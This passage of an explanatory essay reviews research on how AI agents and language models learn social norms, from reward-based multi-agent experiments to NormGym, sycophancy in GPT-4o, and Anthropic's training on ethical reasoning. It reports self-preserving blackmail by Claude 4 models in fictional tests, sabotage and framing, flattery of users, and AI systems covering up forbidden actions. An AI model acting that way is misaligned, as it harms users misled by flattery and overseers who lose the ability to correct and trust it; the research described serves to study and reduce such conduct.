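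The pointless rule helped because enforcing any rule takes the same skill: an agent has to recognise the mark, get close and aim. Compliance has to be learned separately for each berry. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), used 24 kinds of berry. An agent eating at random would break a taboo once in 24 berries if there were one taboo and once in 12 if there were two, so the pointless rule would give enforcers about twice as much practice. In that version, the advantage appeared in the middle stages of learning, as expected if the extra rule mainly speeds learning up.

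Once enforcement becomes reliable, agents score higher by complying. Eating the harmless taboo berry earns four points and being zapped loses 35, so the berry is worth eating only if the chance of punishment is below 4 ÷ 35, or about 11 percent. An agent that learned this perfectly would eat the berry whenever no enforcer was near. In the terms used earlier, it would have reached only rewarded compliance.

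The idea that pointless rules might be useful came from Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, who called them "silly rules" in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). They proved that if such rules are no burden to follow, groups with more of them get higher payoffs. They explained that the more rules a group has, the more often its members can see whether it still enforces them. Köster's explanation combines this information with practice, and may help explain why human societies have so many rules about clothes, food and gestures.

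The agents began with no concept of a rule and no preference for obeying one, but the programmers decided which berries were taboo, made violators visible, and rewarded agents for punishing them. Köster and colleagues say this reward could represent either inner satisfaction or an outside benefit. Their example of decentralised enforcement is medieval Iceland, where citizens could take an outlaw's property without repercussions. If enforcers gain in that way, they need no inherited taste for punishment, but somebody must already have set up the arrangement.

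### Agents that work out what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the ready-made taboos, so only the group's own pattern of punishment makes an act right or wrong. Each agent has a classifier, a separate network that predicts from a view of another agent whether the group would punish that agent. The classifier learns from a public record of who punished whom and who held back.

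Each agent also receives an extra reward when it punishes:

- +α if its classifier puts the chance that the group would punish at 50 percent or more
- −β if its classifier puts the chance below 50 percent

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so an agent that zapped others gained from this reward only if its classifier classified more than two-thirds of its zaps as appropriate. Agents learned to comply because zaps froze them for 25 time steps, and a second zap soon afterwards also took away ten points. They received no extra reward for complying.

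In one of the two games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more of the field that colour fills, so everyone benefits if the group settles on one colour. But half the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted and may turn grey after eating, which makes free-riders easy to spot.

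With the classifier and the extra reward, a single colour filled more than half the field on average across 20 runs. The agents also earned more in total, even after subtracting the penalties for being punished and leaving out the extra reward. The same additions also helped in the other game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Agents with these additions zapped each other at least as often as agents without them, so the improvement came from whom they zapped.

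Some groups settled on blue berries, which nobody preferred. If a few agents happened to plant blue early on and others happened to punish free-riders, the classifiers learned that pattern and the extra reward strengthened it. Vinitsky and colleagues consider this outcome realistic for a model of human norms, since many human norms are harmful or unfair. But it also means that a designer could not rely on such a system to produce good behaviour.

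They also varied the ingredients in the pollution game:

- When agents learned only from punishments they had observed themselves, they did better than agents without the additions but worse than agents with the public record.
- When α and β were equal, earnings fell slightly.
- When the classifier went on learning throughout training, earnings rose quickly and then collapsed.

Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish what caused the collapse. One possibility is that once nobody free-rides, the classifier gets no new examples of free-riders being punished, gradually stops classifying free-riding as punishable, and free-riding returns. In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifier after a set time. Sripada and Stich had similarly allowed that their acquisition mechanism might wind down after adolescence, though not for this reason.

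The classifier uses a single image, so it can learn only norms whose violation leaves a visible sign. For example, it could learn to punish a child with chocolate around his mouth, but not one who had told a lie.

### Whether these agents needed a reward specific to norms

Köster's and Vinitsky's agents learned to comply with norms by learning to avoid punishment, using the same algorithm that taught them to find berries. Heyes explains young children's early compliance in the same way. The result is limited because the penalty for being zapped was built in, whereas a frown can deter a child only if the child finds it unpleasant.

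Enforcement is different, because both teams built in a reward for punishing violators. Vinitsky's design is fairly close to half of Sripada and Stich's model. It has a classifier that learns what the group disapproves of and a motive to punish accordingly, but no motive to comply for its own sake. The classifier uses a general learning method, but its job is specific to norms, and the programmers connected it to a reward with no other use. They also told the agents which events counted as punishments. For these learners, a few general ingredients were not enough to produce all of norm-following, which counts against the minimal claim.

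It doesn't refute that claim, because neither team tried the ingredients Heyes proposes. Heyes thinks early enforcement comes from liking what is familiar and disliking surprise. Programmers could build this by making the prediction error in Ndousse's agents slightly unpleasant and giving them Vinitsky's beam. Zapping an agent that behaved unexpectedly would freeze it, which might end the unpleasant surprise. Agents could then learn to punish unusual behaviour without a classifier or any reward for punishing. If groups of such agents developed stable and useful norms, Heyes's account of enforcement would look much stronger.

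Early in the berry game, hardly anyone plants consistently, so planting is unfamiliar, and agents that dislike surprise would punish the first ones to do it. Groups might then become very good at enforcing idleness. Vinitsky's agents can also lock in bad habits, but they strengthen whatever pattern of punishment the group has, which need not target rare behaviour.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compares agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Some received only the task reward, while others were also rewarded for making outcomes predictable, aligning their values with the other player's, and taking account of who had the advantage. The agents with the additional rewards performed about as well as language models given the same three principles, but those with the task reward alone did not. This is only indirect evidence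 about norms, because the principles concern coordination between two players rather than punishment by a group, but here too designers had to write social considerations into the reward.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) questions whether sanctions should be understood in terms of reward, and treats them mainly as messages. When a diner glares at someone who is talking loudly on the phone, everyone else in the restaurant learns that loud calls are frowned upon there, although nobody has glared at them. Standard reinforcement learning has difficulty explaining this, as Ndousse's failed novices suggest. Vinitsky's classifier is one way around the problem, since it learns from every punishment in the group.

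### Language models as newcomers

Language models might be better suited to reading such messages. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing them in simulated communities whose norms they didn't know. The model joins as a newcomer with a task, such as ordering at a café counter and then leaving. The other agents follow the community's norm, and a red cross appears over anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps, the model can no longer revise its belief about the norm, and it has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm once.

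The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a model cannot recall them from its training. Some forbid an area or a door, and others require people to move only on certain turns, to queue in a zigzag, or to fill seats in a particular order. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the newcomer both finished its task and obeyed the norm.

| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
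| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Best agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |

The human figure somewhat overstates how well people do, because it takes the best performance on each of 25 norms. The last row shows that a model that knew the norm could nearly always follow it, so most failures came from not working out what the norm was.

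The agents trained from scratch had a million steps to learn each norm and still did badly. One version completed its task every time when there were no penalties for collisions or broken norms, but only 10.7 percent of the time with them. Like Ndousse's novices, which gave up after one tile, it may have learned that acting is dangerous without learning which actions to avoid. General learning from punishment can evidently make agents avoid acting instead of teaching them to follow norms.

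The language models learned most from breaking the norm themselves, less from seeing others break it, and almost nothing from seeing others obey it. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others make 173 moves that contradicted this hypothesis without penalty, but revised it only after being penalised itself. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, either exclusively or in combination with learning from their own mistakes.

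The model had no trouble noticing other agents, because at every step the program told it where each one was, what it did and whether it had been sanctioned. A bias towards faces would therefore have added nothing. Memory may partly explain the result. The model kept a permanent record of violations but otherwise saw only the last ten steps, so most examples of obedience were gone by the time they could have been useful. Memory can't explain why the model learned more from its own violations than from other agents', since the record covered both.

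Li and colleagues also tried to train the missing ability into a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and tested it on norms it had not seen. Training it to choose permitted actions raised its success rate from 0 to 2 percent, and training it to judge other agents' actions left the rate at 0. Training it to do both raised the rate to 13.7 percent. This faintly resembles Köster's finding that practice in enforcement helps agents learn to comply, but the trained model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

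NormGym tests only whether a newcomer can work out a norm and obey it. The newcomer can move or wait but cannot sanction anyone, so the test does not cover enforcement. Because every violation draws an immediate public penalty, the test also cannot distinguish a newcomer that has internalized the norm from one that is avoiding the penalty. Letting newcomers sanction others and leaving some violations unpenalized would test both enforcement and internalization.

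## Language models as learners with culture but no kit

The language models in NormGym had to work out norms that researchers had made up. They have learned ordinary norms much better, and how they learned them makes them a partial test of Heyes's claim. A language model begins as a neural network with random settings. In pretraining, it adjusts those settings to predict each next word more accurately across an enormous amount of text. It has the large capacities for learning and memory that the kit requires, and it receives more recorded culture than any child could take in. But it has no social tolerance, liking for approval, or bias towards faces or voices. Any part of norm-following that it masters anyway can be learned without inborn social drives, and the missing drives may explain any part it fails at.

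### How well models judge what is appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings, from 0 to 9, of how appropriate combinations of 37 behaviours and 15 situations were, such as laughing at a job interview. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating of each combination. Even when rounded to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, its estimates were closer to the averages than the ratings of 553 of the 555 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 percent of the participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96 percent.

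The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average while people gave their own ratings. A woman who dislikes gum-chewing on buses may rate it 4 even though she knows most people would rate it 7, and her answer counts as a three-point error. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think their society accepts. They also suggest a fairer test, in which people predict the average too. The models might no longer beat nearly everyone, but they would still have learned a lot about norms, since GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average ratings.

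Some of their mistakes were odd. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4, probably because they thought of hymn books and scripture. It rated mumbling in a cinema 1.3, while people rated it 4.0, perhaps because it didn't account for mumbling being the considerate way to talk there. Different models tended to err in the same direction. A child who had been to church or the cinema would be less likely to make these mistakes.

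Models are much less accurate about how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 combinations of behaviour and situation by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, and their estimates had average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey. None reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the prompt was in Arabic. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers resembled their estimates for the United States.

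The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in behaviour they consider vulgar. If so, text is an uneven record of culture, and a learner that has only text will miss norms that nobody bothers to write down. But the models may also have learned more than these prompts revealed.

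Norm-followers also need to know how others will react when someone breaks a norm. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how observers would and should respond to 450 everyday violations taken from Reddit. People expected a close friend or relative to do nothing 22 percent of the time, and a stranger 60 percent. Six models predicted too much gossip and confrontation, and their predictions were least accurate for strangers. When asked what observers should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards confronting the offender, while people still preferred restraint.

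Rai and colleagues suspect that training text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, though later training may also contribute. People post about a colleague who stole their idea, but seldom about a stranger whose rudeness they ignored. Similarly, the models in NormGym learned almost nothing from watching others obey a norm.

This evidence supports Heyes on one point, that recorded culture contains enough information for a general learner to learn what a society approves of, even if the learner doesn't want approval. Such learning is enough for much of commentary, or saying what people ought to do. The evidence doesn't establish that a child could learn as much in the time available, because a large model trains on thousands of times more words than a child hears.

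### How companies add a reward for approval

Knowing a norm gives a model no reason to comply with it. After pretraining alone, a network will continue a swindler's letter as readily as a judge's ruling. Companies therefore train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT, which in simplified form is:

1. Train the network on good replies written by people or by existing models.
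2. Give it a prompt and have it write replies.
3. Score each reply using several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
4. Adjust the network so that replies with high scores become more likely and those with low scores less likely.

People cannot score every reply, so developers often train a second network, called a preference model, to predict which replies people would prefer. They then use its predictions as a reward.

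This is an artificial social reward. Like Byrnes's Approval Reward, it uses a learned predictor of human approval to drive further learning, but it normally stops when training stops. A released model keeps the habits it learned from the reward, and they do not fade when users express no approval.

The habits depend on what earned the reward. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.3 for how much the user likes it, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the user's liking and 1 − w the weight on quality, the totals are:

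candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.8 − 0.5w

flattering: 0.4(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.4 + 0.5w

Candour wins when w is below 0.4 and flattery wins when it is above, so a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns.

Something like this happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update trained partly on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

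Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this failing, known as sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI had no specific test for it before the release. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, which could not show whether the model was pleasing them too much.

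In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, because bad advice eventually disappoints people, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, complained that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

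Language models still flatter users, but this flattery can now be measured. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier used criteria such as whether Claude pushed back and whether its praise was proportional to the merit of people's ideas. It classified 9 percent of these conversations as sycophantic, but 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. On these two subjects, users may badly want agreement and Claude often cannot check the facts. The classifier may miss subtle flattery, so the true rates could be higher.

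Wanting approval can make children flatter people too. But if a child flatters her brother by praising his cruelty, her parents may still disapprove, whereas usually only one person sees a chatbot's reply. A thumbs-up records that this person was pleased, which is a poor measure of what a wider group approves of. Companies can reduce the problem by choosing who rates the replies. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that paid raters can work like jurors, applying written instructions instead of voting for what they like. The model then learns to satisfy the instructions, so whoever writes them decides which norms it follows.

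### Training on cases, reasons and stories

A designer can train a model on only a tiny fraction of the situations it will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to make good behaviour carry over to the rest. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one, a model learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe.

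Kutasov and colleagues gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4, then averaged its rate of misconduct over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22 percent |
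| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15 percent |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | About 30 million tokens | 3 percent |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1 percent |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1 percent |

To get more ethical reasoning into the replies, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote them instructions about values, then removed those instructions before training. The reasoning was in the explanations that users could read, not in a hidden chain of thought.

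The advice is the most interesting case because it hardly resembled the tests. In training, a person faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, whereas in the tests Claude had to act. The model trained on advice also did better than the others in a broader automated audit of behaviour. But advice was not enough by itself, as the rate of misconduct was 19 percent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why.

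In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results resemble Heyes's account of older children, who learn from conversation why rules exist and can then apply them more widely. They do not establish that hearing reasons creates understanding, because Claude had already absorbed many explanations of why blackmail is wrong, and the training may mainly have made it use what it knew. The tests also read like thrillers, and Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 sometimes treated them as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in fiction would. If so, a low rate of misconduct in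 such tests may be weak evidence of how a model behaves when its actions have real consequences.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A system that complies only when it might be caught would be expected to cover up its violations, although these cover-ups could have had other causes.

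The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over much further than other training, but not that any of it carries over far enough, and they experimented mainly on older and smaller models than Anthropic's largest. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Lindsey also notes that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. This makes a model's stated reasons weaker evidence of why it acted, much like reasons that people invent after they act.

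### Following norms by completing patterns

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, explain norm-following in people and in language models by the same process, which they call predictive pattern completion. They suppose that a person acts as if answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? In their account, a brain network that works much like a language model predicts the answer to the last question, and the person acts on it.

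Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that people are forbidden to eat apples, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana. The model does not calculate how rewarding either fruit would be.

Sanctions, meaning anything that conveys approval or disapproval, work by changing what people remember. Leibo and colleagues call an actor sensitive to a negative sanction if:

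p(a given o and m′) < p(a given o and m)

Here a is an action, o is what the actor observes and m is the actor's memory. m′ is the same memory, except that disapproval follows at least one earlier instance of the action. The disapproval need not be aimed at the actor, as with the diner's glare in the restaurant, and the actor may only have heard about it through gossip. After someone has recalled a rule often enough, the network learns it and the person follows it without thinking.

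This offers another explanation of why the Victorian girl keeps standing up when the smiles stop. In a crude version of the theory, the chance that she stands equals the share of remembered occasions on which children like her stood. If they stood on all 40 occasions she remembers, and she then stands ten more times without a smile, the share is 50 out of 50. She is as likely to stand as before, whereas under the reward equation she would have almost stopped. But if she then watches her cousins stay seated 50 times, the share falls to half. Good manners would fade mainly because other people had abandoned them, rather than because the praise had stopped. This makes the girl more likely to keep complying when nobody is watching, but also more likely to copy people who behave badly.

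The theory fits some of the findings about Claude surprisingly well. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the name had changed its answer to "What kind of person am I?" Stories about well-behaved AIs could improve Claude's behavior by changing what it expects an AI to do. The theory fits flattery less well, because OpenAI traced flattery to a reward, and the theory is meant to explain behavior without rewards.

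Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than theories based on reward, because nobody has to specify a reward function. They don't claim that those theories fit the evidence worse, or deny that incentives affect people. They admit that their theory has no obvious role for dopamine, which the haloperidol experiment linked to learning from other people.

A bigger difficulty for Heyes's question is that the theory assumes a network that already has social common sense, as if it had trained on a huge collection of text. Leibo and colleagues expect newcomers to adopt a group's norms if they recognise which actions are sanctions and complete patterns much as the group does. An adult immigrant may be able to do both, but a newborn must first develop these abilities. An inborn liking for smiles would help by marking some reactions as good before the child knew any conventions. The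 theory might therefore describe adults well and still need something like the kit to explain how children start learning norms.

### How models differ from children

Language models are trained on text written by people who had the kit, along with whatever else people inherit. Their apologies, complaints, praise and gossip record what they cared about as well as what they knew. A model can reproduce a guilty person's reasoning because guilty people wrote it down. A model's success at following norms therefore doesn't prove that culture alone can produce them, since creatures without human social drives might never have produced that culture.

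A model also learns in a different order from a child. Heyes thinks children comply with rules before they can reason about them, whereas a model first learns to talk about rules, and companies then train it to comply. During pretraining, it only processes records of caregivers smiling or frowning and never gets such reactions to its own behavior, so we can infer little from its weaknesses about what a child could learn by living with people. When a model fails to comply, the cause could be its lack of either the kit or a childhood.

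Finally, people designed the approval training. They chose the raters, wrote the instructions and set the weights, and when GPT-4o flattered its users, they restored the older version. Evolution had no engineers to notice such a failure and correct it within days. So even if approval training eventually produced a reliable norm-follower, that would not show that a stronger liking for approval was enough to make human ancestors follow norms.
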